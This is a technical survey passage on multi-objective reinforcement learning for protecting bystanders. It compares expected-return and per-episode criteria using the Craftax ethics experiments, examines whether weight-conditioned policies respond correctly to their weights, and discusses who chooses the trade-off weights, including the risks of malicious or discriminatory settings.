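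To put numbers on the bus example, let the score be the learner's own return if the neighbour gets at least −31, and −100 otherwise:

| Policy | Average return pair | Episodes in which the neighbour is late | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−25, −33) | 100% | −100 | −100 |
| C | (−33, −25) | 0% | −33 | −33 |
| D | (−30, −30) | 0% | −30 | **−30** |
| Fair coin between B and C | (−29, −29) | 50% | −29 | −66.5 |
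| B three times in four, otherwise C | (−27, −31) | 75% | **−27** | −83.25 |

The best policy under SER meets the limit exactly on average but makes the neighbour late in three episodes out of four. Under ESR, that policy is worse than the fair coin, and D is the best.

The convexity theorem is correct, but it doesn't justify linear weights here, because it concerns expected returns and the requirement applies to each episode. Covering the entire front of expected returns wouldn't help either, since D isn't on that front once the learner may randomise. Hayes and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR. Researchers have since proposed one based on comparing whole distributions of returns. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe it as containing, in theory, every optimal policy under both criteria.

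### Fair on average, unfair every time

People who care about fairness can take either side of this question. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use a score that sorts the returns and puts more weight on whoever is worse off. They prove that a policy that randomises can match or beat every deterministic policy on this score. With weights of 0.7 for the worse-off agent and 0.3 for the other, randomising looks like the fairest option in Craft World, because the fair coin scores −29, while D scores −30 and B and C each score −30.6.

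But this calculation averages over episodes before scoring. If we score each episode first and then average, the coin gets −30.6, the same as B or C alone, and D is the fairest. One of Siddique and colleagues' test problems is managing sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, both of which are endangered. A wildlife agency gets only one run, and a policy that balanced the two species on average by losing the otters in half of its runs and the abalone in the other half would be a disaster in every run.

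Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. Before recharging, it can give three rides in the first, two in the second, or one in each. They score outcomes by the square root of the product of the two ride counts, so the score is 0 if either neighbourhood gets no rides. One ride in each gives a score of 1. Choosing between the other two plans with a fair coin flip gives an average of 1.5 rides in the first neighbourhood and 1 in the second, for an SER score of about 1.22, the highest possible. The ESR score is 0, because on every shift one neighbourhood gets no rides.

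Both of these utility functions are concave, so by Jensen's inequality the ESR score can never exceed the SER score. A high SER score is therefore an optimistic estimate of how single episodes will go. Peng and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a guarantee for SER has none for ESR.

### Why the agent has to keep count

Optimising single episodes is harder, partly because the agent needs to remember what has already happened. Suppose an agent passes its neighbour's lawn twice and can cut across each time. The lawn recovers from one crossing but not from two. Consider three ways of behaving:

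- The agent tosses one coin and does the same thing both times. The lawn dies in half of all episodes.
- The agent tosses a new coin each time. The lawn dies in a quarter of them.
- The agent tosses a coin the first time and does the opposite the second time. The lawn always survives.

All three policies cut across the lawn half the time at each passing, so they have identical occupancies and cross it once per episode on average. No measure built from average returns can distinguish them. Only the last policy protects the lawn, and it needs memory because its second choice depends on its first.

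To allow for this, Peng and colleagues compute the value of each combination of state, time remaining and reward so far. They round the accumulated rewards to a grid to keep the number of combinations manageable. A finer grid brings the answer closer to the optimum but takes longer to compute. Their guarantee requires a smooth utility function, which rules out a sharp limit such as the −31 in the bus example. The number of objectives also has to stay small.

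### The Craftax experiment

Singh and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in a large environment. They defined three dilemmas in Craftax, each meant to make the unethical action the profitable one:

- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, every unit of wood beyond the first eight in an episode is a violation.
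- In Proportional Force, the agent commits a violation if it kills a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for every violation, in three versions: the episode ends at the first violation, ends at the fourth, or continues regardless. The second sweeps over five linear weights. The third is the self-adjusting penalty with a budget for average violations, known as the Lagrangian method. The fourth scores each episode separately. With $R$ for the game return, $v$ for the number of violations and $k$ for the number allowed, its utility function is

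$$u(R,v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v$$

where σ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a charge for each violation. With $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, an episode with a return of 34 scores 34 if the agent kills nothing, 32.9 after one kill and −1.9 after two. On this dilemma a kill is worth about 2.5 points of game return, so the agent has a reason to use its allowance and a much stronger reason to stop there.

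Singh and colleagues train on this with PPO by rewarding the agent at each step with the change in $u$ since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final score. For an agent with 30 points and one kill, a second kill brings an immediate loss of about 31 points, whereas under a linear weight it would lower the score by no more than the first did. The agent's input also includes its running totals, which show how much of the allowance is left.

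The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three per setting. Fixed penalties and agents without any ethical training together used 30 runs, linear weights 45, the Lagrangian method 36, and the per-episode method with its controls 72. Singh and colleagues then put every agent in the same environment, with no penalties and no early endings, and counted violations over about 2,400 episodes per setting.

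#### The same averages

The methods were indistinguishable by average return and average violations. On No Killing, an agent without ethical training had a return of 37.1 and killed an animal in 95% of episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the return by between five and six points for every method. Between these extremes, the results from all the methods lay along the same frontier.

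We would expect this from the occupancy argument. Average return and average violations are both linear in the occupancy, so linear weights can already trace the whole frontier. Singh and colleagues remark that if a method had appeared to beat that frontier, it would only have shown that the linear agents were badly tuned.

#### Different worst episodes

The differences appeared in single episodes. The table compares three agents that had similar returns on No Killing. The last column gives the average number of kills over the worst tenth of episodes.

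| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent never killed three animals in one episode, while both of the others sometimes did. In a separate control, agents that saw the running totals but trained on a linear weight behaved like ordinary linear agents. They had 1.12 kills in the worst tenth of episodes at a return of 32.5, compared with 1.18 at 32.9 for agents without the totals. The improvement must therefore come from the utility function rather than from the running totals alone.

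The linear agent's higher return, which Singh and colleagues say makes the comparison generous to it, came from killing more often. It killed at least one animal in 76% of episodes, while the other two agents did so in about half. Some of its bad episodes therefore reflect a more permissive point on the shared frontier. A stricter linear weight brought the worst tenth down to 1.18, but its return was about 1.3 points lower than the per-episode agent's. That is a real disadvantage, though a much smaller one than the gap between 2.20 and 1.04 suggests.

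The Lagrangian agent is the better comparison, since its average return and average rate of killing were almost the same as the per-episode agent's. The difference between them is statistically clear but small, at about nine extra episodes over the limit per thousand. This hardly matters when the victim is a cow in a game, but it would matter a great deal if each violation meant a serious injury.

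On Sustainability the gap was far larger. At similar returns of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode method and 3.73 for the Lagrangian, and 10% of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian. This evidence is weaker, though, because one of the three runs collapsed and the penalty for each violation was so close to the value of the extra wood that the agent had little incentive to use its allowance. Proportional Force provided no evidence either way, because even the agent without ethical training hardly ever attacked from a distance.

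Allowing more harm did not increase the return. When Singh and colleagues raised the allowance on No Killing from one kill to two and then four, the return went from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2, while the kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of the reward to be gained from killing came with the first kill. A designer who had guessed an allowance of four would have accepted more kills without gaining any return.

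#### Stating the rule or learning it

Singh and colleagues also tried learning the utility function from pairs of episodes, which they labelled automatically with their own rule. On No Killing, this worked about as well as writing the rule down. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, so the data didn't constrain how the learned function rated two or more. At high returns, it gave three violations a higher utility than one. Learning a limit from examples therefore requires some examples in which agents break it.

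The per-episode method's step-by-step rewards add up to the right total only without discounting, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99, and this mismatch shifted returns by as much as three or four points. The method makes bad episodes rare but does not rule them out, because both the agent and the game involve chance. All the results come from one game.

### When harm may be averaged

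Singh and colleagues still see a use for averages. If a limit concerns long-run use of electricity or bandwidth, low use in one episode makes up for high use in another, and the simpler Lagrangian method is enough. But if the agent kills an animal in one episode, behaving well in later ones does not make up for it.

Roijers and colleagues offer a more general test. Averaging first makes sense if the same person is affected every time and the returns accumulate, but it makes less sense if each episode affects somebody new or if there will be only a few episodes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times, so that early days compensate for late ones. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day.

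In Craft World, if the two agents share the key every day and nothing depends on when they finish, each takes about 2,900 steps over a hundred days with the coin and 3,000 with D. The coin is better for both, though they could get the same averages without chance by taking turns. If a new neighbour arrives each day, half of the newcomers get −33 and have no later day to make up for it. The coin still gives every newcomer the same chance of going first, and many people would accept that when the worst result is a few lost minutes, but it would be much harder to defend if −33 meant missing dialysis.

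The effect of a per-episode limit on harm also depends on how long an episode lasts. A Craftax episode ends when the agent dies or runs out of time, and the next one starts with a fresh allowance. For a delivery robot, "one minor collision per episode" could mean one per trip or one per month. An engineer may have chosen the episode length for convenience in training, but it would also determine how often the robot is allowed to bump into people.

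Mertens and colleagues argue that some harms need limits on several timescales at once. Their example is exposure to toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker in a day, while small doses may do damage over a month or years. Limiting the daily risk requires a utility function that applies at each step, before anything is added up. Limiting the monthly total requires ESR, and limiting the long-run average requires SER.

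They simulated three workers of different skill who share three tasks over 30 days. Ignoring random variation, the most dangerous task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 units a day and the least skilled 56. The utility functions penalise doses above about 25 units in a day and 400 in a month. An agent that considered only single days mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. By the simulation's figures, that keeps everyone under the daily limit but gives the most skilled worker about 525 units a month. The ESR agent rotated the workers so that all three stayed near 400 a month, but this sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent kept two workers under the limit and, in the researchers' word, "sacrificed" the least experienced.

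The agent that considers all three timescales put the least experienced worker on the worst task even more often than the SER agent did, so it did not protect everybody. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the job is too dangerous for three people, and that an employer who looked at only one timescale might not notice. Each criterion needed a different training algorithm, which may account for some of the differences, and there were only three runs of each.

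Another, simpler reason for the sacrifice is that each utility function adds up the three workers' scores, so two safe workers can outweigh one who is poisoned. Scoring each month separately stops a good month from cancelling a bad one, but one worker's safety can still cancel another's injury.

Alamdari and colleagues also considered alternatives to this kind of sum. One counts only the bystander who would be worst off. Another lowers the agent's reward when it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for leaving them better off. In their example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for six others, who enter from different places. If the agent maximises the average, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it may not make anyone worse off, it puts the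 doll back where it found it, because moving it would harm one of them.

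## Whether changing the weight changes behaviour as intended

An owner who adjusts a weight-conditioned policy relies on the network to use the weight it receives. Training encourages this, but a network can also learn one decent behaviour and repeat it whatever the weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the field's usual scores can detect this failure. They use "controllability" to mean the degree to which changing the weight changes behaviour in the intended direction.

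### Three games and one adjustable agent

The experiments used three games with three rewards each. In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid, and each earns rewards for eating food and the remains of dead snakes, with a penalty for crashing. MOBA is a simplified battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It rewards gaining experience and destroying towers, and penalises dying.

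The adjustable agent was PPO conditioned on the weight. The two comparison agents were a "blind" agent, trained the same way with random weights it never saw, and ordinary PPO with a single reward. Only the adjustable agent can respond to the weights, so it should score clearly higher than the others in every game on any measure of controllability.

The researchers trained each kind of agent 30 times per game and kept the best runs, judged by success in the game and by return at equal weights. They then tested the agents at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights:

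| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| MOBA | Blind | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | Adjustable | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Blind | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake | Adjustable | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Blind | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
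| Tetris | Adjustable | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

Ordinary PPO, which has no dial at all, had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in both MOBA and Snake.

### How the usual scores go wrong

For the MOBA hypervolumes, the researchers rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point at −0.1, so the largest possible hypervolume was 1.1³, or 1.331. Ordinary PPO scored 1.330, which means it came close to the best result on all three objectives at once. A team that plays well probably dies less, gains more experience and destroys more towers, so the objectives conflicted little and the hypervolume mostly measured skill.

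Expected utility has a different flaw, because it assumes that the agent uses the best policy in its set for each weight. Suppose the Craft World learner's dial is reversed, so that with 90% of the weight on the neighbour it behaves as it should at 10%. It still produces all three behaviours, so its hypervolume stays at 1,518 and its expected utility at −27.0. But the average score it earns is −32.0, which is worse than the −29.0 that a learner with no dial would get by always returning the key.

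Cosine similarity, the last score in the table, measures the angle between the weights and the returns. To give users more precise control over trade-offs, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, trained one policy to produce results in the region of the Pareto front that matches the user's weights. They used an optimisation algorithm regularised towards those weights. They also analysed the method theoretically and reported significantly better controllability than existing methods in environments with up to six objectives.

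That result is encouraging, but according to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, it is based on cosine similarity, which doesn't show the direction of an error. With equal weights, rescaled returns of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) both score 0.93, although the first favours the task and the second favours the bystander. An agent that ignores the weights can also score well. In Snake, ordinary PPO tied with the adjustable agent.

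### Ranking weights against returns

de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking each objective separately with Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the tested weights on an objective from lowest to highest, ranks the returns on that objective in the same way, and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}\big(R(W),\, R(V)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W)}\;\sigma_{R(V)}}$$

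Here $R(W)$ and $R(V)$ are the ranks of the weights and the returns, and σ is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always brought a lower return. The adjustable agent's results were as follows:

| Game | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation |
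|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing lines: 0.87 | Fast drops: 0.73 | Rotation: 0.70 |
| MOBA | Experience: 0.74 | Avoiding death: 0.52 | Towers: 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoiding death: 0.96 | Food: −0.16 | Eating remains: −0.66 |

In Tetris, all three weights did roughly what their names suggest. In MOBA, raising the weight on towers had no clear effect. In Snake, one weight worked almost perfectly, but a higher weight on eating remains went with a lower return from eating them. An average over the three objectives would have hidden this difference.

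These figures describe only the selected runs, and others among the 30 might respond differently. The researchers chose those runs for playing well, so they may not be the most controllable.

Jiang and colleagues found that controllability can fall as hypervolume rises. Their ordering score rescales the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship. On a problem with 100 demands and 100 resources, a network designed for graphs had more than four times the hypervolume of a plain network, but its ordering score was only 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the plain network. Choosing by hypervolume alone would therefore have favoured the graph network, even though it barely followed the weights.

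### When no response is the right response

A flat response isn't always a fault. The best Craft World learner returns the key at every coefficient between 1/90 and 1, so its behaviour shouldn't change in that range. A reversed response can't be right there, however. Suppose policy P is best at coefficient α and policy Q is best at a higher coefficient β. Then

$$T_P + \alpha B_P \ge T_Q + \alpha B_Q \quad\text{and}\quad T_Q + \beta B_Q \ge T_P + \beta B_P$$

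where $T$ is the task return and $B$ the bystander's return. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(\beta - \alpha)(B_Q - B_P) \ge 0$$

Since β is larger than α, Q must be at least as good for the bystander as P. With more than two objectives, the same argument holds if the other weights keep their ratio to each other. The 30 sets of weights in the games also changed that ratio, so even optimal policies could produce a mildly negative correlation there. But when all the weight is on eating remains, the best policy is by definition the one that eats the most remains, so a strong reversal is hard to explain this way.

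The flat response to towers in MOBA is harder to interpret. Destroying a tower earns 4.53, while a unit of experience earns less than 0.002. A small weight on towers might therefore be enough to make the agent attack them, in which case increasing the weight further should change nothing. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this happened or the agent ignored the weight.

Flat stretches can make rank correlation misleading in another way. If we test a perfect Craft World learner at 30 evenly spaced shares of the weight for the neighbour, from 0 to 1, it strands the neighbour at one of them, returns the key at 14 and waits at 15. These ties lower its correlation to 0.88. A faulty learner that strands its neighbour at every share up to 24%, when it should stop at about 1%, scores 0.92 because its three behaviours are spread more evenly over the 30 settings. Rank correlation measures whether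 the behaviours come in the right order, but not whether they change at the right weights.

Huang and colleagues use a related measure called rank accuracy, the fraction of pairs of settings in which the higher weight brings a strictly higher return. Their walking robots scored between 79% and 94%. The perfect Craft World learner would score only 55%, because every tie counts as a failure. Rank accuracy suits features that can change by small amounts, such as step width, better than either-or choices, such as whether to return a key.

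Some apparent failures of control are disagreements about what the weight means. *One Model for All* describes a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. Agents trained on weighted sums, at weights from 0.1 to 0.9, produced results dominated by one objective, and the paper treats this as a failure to follow the user's preference. But if the hourly yields of fish and wood stay roughly constant, an agent that maximises a weighted sum should spend all its time on whichever activity is worth more under the weights. Someone who enters 0.6 for wood and expects a 60% share of wood needs a method that treats the number as a target.

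### A dial for someone else's welfare

Suppose people complain that a delivery robot blocks the pavement, and its owner raises the weight on bystanders' welfare. If the robot's behaviour should change but doesn't, the pavement stays blocked, and the owner may stop looking for other remedies because the recorded setting looks considerate. If raising the weight makes the robot cause more trouble, an owner who trusts the setting will keep raising it after each complaint and make the problem worse.

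A reversal could happen even if each weight is applied to the right objective. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one objective means less on the others. In Snake, staying alive gets less weight as eating remains gets more, and a snake that dies early can't eat much. This explanation of the Snake result is only a guess, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues think the result may point to a problem in the reward design. A robot could fail in a similar way if it learned to keep its balance from the task reward. With nearly all the weight on avoiding harm to bystanders, it might fall more often and perhaps hit a bystander.

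In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) guard against this in a four-legged robot by giving the rewards for posture and regular foot contact a weight that the user can't change. The user can still trade off following commands, stability and energy efficiency. Under difficult simulated conditions, this robot fell in 6% of trials, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs.

Changing the weights also worked well. Over 100 sets of weights in simulation, the average correlation between a weight and its objective was 0.843. On a real robot, with five trials per condition, changing only the weights reduced energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the largest tilt of the body by up to 59.0%, compared with balanced weights. This is good evidence that changing the weights can adjust a physical robot's behaviour, though all three objectives concern the robot's own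 movement.

A robot can also succeed at its task even when it no longer responds to steering as intended. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested methods for making a robot take a requested route. One method used a weighted sum. At large values of its weight, the robot succeeded as often as it had without steering, because it no longer followed the requested route. An owner who checked only whether deliveries arrived would not notice a similar failure to go around the neighbour's garden.

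### Why a policy stops responding

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for why changing the weight can fail to change behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, they found that the updates for different objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. When a method adds up the advantages before updating the policy, they partly cancel. In these experiments, this removed 60% to 65% of their total size. The weakened signal can lead the network to settle on a safe average behaviour for every weight.

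Some of this cancellation is correct, because an action that helps one party exactly as much as it hurts the other, after weighting, shouldn't become more or less likely. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that the order of operations still matters. Their method clips the update for each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also adds a penalty that pushes the policy to behave differently at different weights:

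$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w}')\big) - \kappa\,\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\|_1\Big)^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the weights **w** and the nearby weights **w**′. The penalty is smallest when this difference is κ times the distance between the weights. Without the penalty, the policy for a simulated humanoid made the same trade-off whatever the weights.

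The collapse can improve a standard score called sparsity, which measures the gaps between the solutions an agent finds. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better. On the humanoid task, several earlier methods, including that of Yang, Zhou and colleagues, had a sparsity of 0. Ambadkar and colleagues interpret this as total collapse, since a single solution has no gaps. The result weakens Yang, Zhou and colleagues' report of better controllability, although a rival team ran the tests.

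The penalty would need care if one of the objectives were harm, because it makes the policy vary its actions even where the best behaviour is constant, as it is for coefficients between 1/90 and 1 in Craft World. It also doesn't specify which way the actions should change, so only the rest of the training can ensure that the change helps the bystander when the bystander's weight rises. Late weighting is not always better, either. In one of the two simulators that Huang and colleagues used, combining the rewards at the start made behaviour respond about twice as strongly to each weight, but it also disturbed the other objectives more.

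### The cost of an adjustable policy

In the MOBA, ordinary PPO beat the adjustable agent by 2.31 to 1.69 on expected utility. Adding the weights as an input didn't cause the lower score, because the blind agent, which isn't given them, scored 1.65. In Snake, adding them closed nearly all of the gap between the blind agent and ordinary PPO.

Other differences could explain the rest. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tuned the adjustable agent's training settings only in Tetris, where it had the best scores, and used the default settings in the other two games. Also, only the multi-objective version of MOBA included the penalty for dying, so ordinary PPO seems to have trained on a simpler reward.

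Other experiments are more favourable. Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method the same amount of experience, and their single policy beat methods that store many policies. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, its hypervolume was about 2.5 times that of the best rival. Mousa and colleagues report that their adjustable robot failed less often than specialists trained for one priority. These results, and similar ones for chatbots from Lee and colleagues, suggest that a large loss isn't inevitable. But Ambadkar and colleagues compared their policy only with other multi-objective methods, so their results don't show how far it falls short of the best fixed-weight agent.

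### Weights between the tests, and weights that change

A policy can respond correctly at every tested weight and still fail at weights in between. Thirty evenly spaced shares are 3.4 percentage points apart, so in Craft World only the setting at exactly 0 falls in the range where the learner should keep the key. Huang and colleagues start their sweeps at 0.05, which would miss that range. They mainly measure response by the average slope over the sweep. With even steps, this equals the change in behaviour between the first and last weights divided by the difference between those weights, so a reversal in the middle would not affect it.

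Training on a wide range of weights may also make control harder to learn. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models responded better to the weights as the training range narrowed. A designer who knows that nobody will want to give the bystander a share below 5% might therefore get more reliable control by leaving those weights out of training. This would also make it harder for an owner to request the worst behaviour, although the network might behave unexpectedly if someone entered an excluded weight.

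Some owners will want to change the weight while the agent is working. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) varies the weights during a movement to help physical robots perform difficult motions. In a Tetris episode of 1,000 steps, de las Heras Molins and colleagues favoured fast drops and clearing lines equally for the first half, then moved all the weight to rotation. After a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated its pieces much more often.

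That is only one episode, and the agent can start rotating a piece at any time. In Craft World, if the owner raises the coefficient to 2 after the agent has taken the key, the agent can no longer let its neighbour go first. If it has already left with the key, no change to the weight will help. Training usually keeps the weight fixed for a whole episode, so the agent also has no reason to keep options open in case its owner's priorities change.

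### A test for harm

A convincing test would need a bystander whose own outcomes the researchers can measure, and a comparison that shows where the response ought to be flat. The sweeps that Huang and colleagues use are a good starting point. In an environment like MOBA, with a bystander added, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Train separate agents at 11 fixed weights on the bystander's welfare, and an adjustable agent with the same tuning effort. Include a blind agent as a control.
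2. Use the fixed-weight agents to find roughly where the best behaviour changes, and test the adjustable agent at many weights around those points. Leave some ranges of weights out of its training and test those too.
3. At each weight, record the task return, the bystander's return and the share of episodes with serious harm. Also compare the adjustable agent's weighted score with the best that any fixed-weight agent gets at that weight.
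4. Change the weight during some episodes, both before and after the last moment at which the agent can prevent the harm.
5. Repeat the training 30 times and report the worst run as well as the average.

Comparing weighted scores would expose the fault in the Craft World learner that beat the perfect one on rank correlation. With 20% of the weight on the neighbour, the faulty learner keeps the key and scores −43.8, while returning the key would score −26.6. The comparison would also avoid penalising an agent for a flat response where the fixed-weight agents show one too.

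Researchers should count serious harm separately, because an average can hide it, and rare harm takes many episodes to detect. If an agent completes 300 episodes at one weight without stranding anyone, the researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of stranding is below 1%. In Snake, the averages for each set of weights came from only four episodes, each with many snakes.

The adjustable agent should fail the test if, in any of the 30 runs, a higher weight on the bystander reliably leads to more harm. The test would not take very long in a fast simulator. Each MOBA run took about four minutes, so training 30 agents at each of 11 fixed weights would take about 22 hours.

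## Who makes the choice once it is deferred

Even if an agent responds perfectly to its weight, someone still has to set that weight. Supporters of choosing it after training usually assume that the agent's owner will compare the available trade-offs and pick one. But by then the designers have made most of the decisions that shape the result, and the person who bears the harm may have had no part in any of them.

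### Decisions that come before the owner's

The table lists these decisions for Craft World, where the learner can leave with the only key (A), return it on the way out (B) or let its neighbour go first (C). D is the hypothetical compromise between B and C.

| Decision | Who usually decides | When | Effect in Craft World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Designer | Before training | Only one neighbour has a reward |
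| What counts as harm, and in what units | Designer | Before training | A stranded neighbour loses 100 points |
| Whether the agent may randomise | Designer | Before training | If it may, a coin toss has a better average than D |
| Which weights to train on | Designer | Before training | With coefficients from 0.05 upwards, A is never the best policy |
| Which policies to keep | Designer or inspector | After training | Without A, no setting strands the neighbour |
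| Which setting is the default | Manufacturer | Before deployment | Owners who never open the settings get this one |
| Which weight to use | Owner | In use | The owner picks from whatever is left |

Only the last decision comes after deployment, and an earlier decision can make it pointless. For example, without the 100-point penalty, no positive coefficient makes the learner return the key.

Designers also decide what the agent can perceive. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) simulated a car that splashes water when it drives fast through a puddle, which is worse near a pedestrian. The car learned from feedback which actions to avoid. It did worse when the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the information it learned from, because the same speed caused a splash only some of the time. An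 owner who cared strongly about pedestrians could then only make such a car slow down everywhere.

Whoever gives the feedback also helps define harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared a strict reviewer, who rejects every action with a side effect, with a lenient one, who rejects only severe cases. The agent never learns about mild harm from the lenient reviewer, so the owner can't later ask it to avoid mild harm.

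Keeping the objectives separate makes it easier to tell whose decision went wrong. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase because swerving would have raised its chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The fault lies in the robot's predictions if it overestimated that chance, or in the trade-off if the estimate was right but the family would have accepted a small bump to save the vase.

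### When the user is not the one harmed

Hayes and colleagues recommend what they call the utility-based approach, which starts from the user's preferences:

1. Collect whatever is already known about the user's preferences.
2. Decide which kinds of policy are acceptable, such as whether the agent may randomise.
3. Work out what set of policies these answers call for.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds this set.
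5. If the set has more than one policy, design a way for the user to choose.

They object to fixing the weight early because it gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else. For a water reservoir, they suggest that a local council or government choose from the set of trained policies, since farmers, businesses and residents around the lake have different interests. A council is accountable to at least some of the people whose property could be flooded.

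The owner of a delivery robot isn't accountable to the people on the pavement. In Craft World, a deployer who sets the weight to zero saves 1 point and makes the other agent lose 90. If the engineers learn in step 1 that the deployer cares only about the task, the remaining steps lead them to train a single policy, A. The neighbour would be stranded even though the engineers had followed the approach correctly. The approach protects bystanders only to the extent that the user cares about them or someone else has a say in who counts as the user.

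Hayes and colleagues do describe a way to build fairness into the set itself, for agents that treat other agents' welfare as objectives. One sorts each return pair from worst to best and takes running totals, which gives the Lorenz vector:

$$\mathbf{L}(\mathbf{V}) = (v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)} + v_{(2)})$$

Here $v_{(1)}$ is the return of whoever does worse. A policy stays in the set only if no other policy's Lorenz vector dominates its own.

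| Policy | Return of the worse-off agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | −123 | −147 |
| B | −33 | −58 |
| C | −33 | −58 |
| D | −30 | −60 |

A drops out because the other three beat it on both numbers. B and C tie, so the rule doesn't favour either agent, and D stays in because its worse-off agent does better than the one in B or C. The parties could then negotiate over B, C and D without anyone having specified a weight.

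The fairness rule still depends on the units. If the designer records the neighbour's rewards in units ten times as large, the neighbour's returns become −12.3, −3.3, −2.5 and −3. The learner is now the worse-off agent under every policy, and A gives it the highest return, so A returns to the set. C and D drop out because B dominates both. The owner would then choose between A, which strands the neighbour, and B, which returns the key.

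In their 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, Vamplew and colleagues go further and require that the choice of policy reflect the interests of everyone it affects. They warn that a utility function written in advance may represent only average preferences and neglect minorities, and that voting takes time and has well-known defects. Two voters in Craft World are enough to show one such defect. The learner's owner likes A best and the neighbour likes C best, so a vote on first choices ties A with C, and B gets no votes even though both voters rank it second.

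They also discuss the product of everyone's utilities, the rule behind the robot taxi example. This rule is attractive because multiplying one party's utilities by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the returns have to be positive, so someone must choose a zero point for each party. If zero is −40 for the learner and −130 for the neighbour, B's product is 15 × 97 = 1,455 and C's is 7 × 105 = 735, so B wins. Swapping the two zero points swaps the products, and C wins. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, by Kim, Moondra and colleagues, works with a family of such rules and notes that stakeholders find it hard to agree on how to combine their preferences.

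### Weights that aim at harm

A careless owner might leave the caring coefficient at zero, but Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also set it to reduce others' wellbeing or agency on purpose. Their formula accepts any real number, so a malicious owner could choose a negative one. At a coefficient of −2, a learner holding the key would score highest by never leaving. Each extra step takes 1 point from both the learner and the waiting neighbour, but the neighbour's loss adds 2 to the learner's score.

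A convex coverage set for positive weights contains no policy trained for negative weights. A weight-conditioned network, however, might accept −2 as an input even though it was never trained on negative weights, and nobody could be sure what it would do. Rejecting negative inputs is easy, but it won't stop someone who can retrain the agent.

Separate coefficients for different bystanders also allow discrimination. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the same technique can systematize unfair treatment as well as fair treatment. A delivery company could give its customers a coefficient of 1 and everyone else 0. Requiring one coefficient for all bystanders would prevent this, but it would also stop the company from giving extra protection to people in wheelchairs. As a further safeguard, Alamdari and colleagues suggest simulating the finished policy in many variations of its environment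 before using it, though they don't consider this foolproof.

### Choosing from a display

The most direct way to choose is to look at the options. If there are only a few policies, Hayes and colleagues suggest showing the user the return vector of each. For larger sets, they point to earlier work in which a program has the user compare pairs of options and uses the answers to build a statistical model of the user's utility function. The model needs fewer answers because it assumes that more of any objective is never worse.

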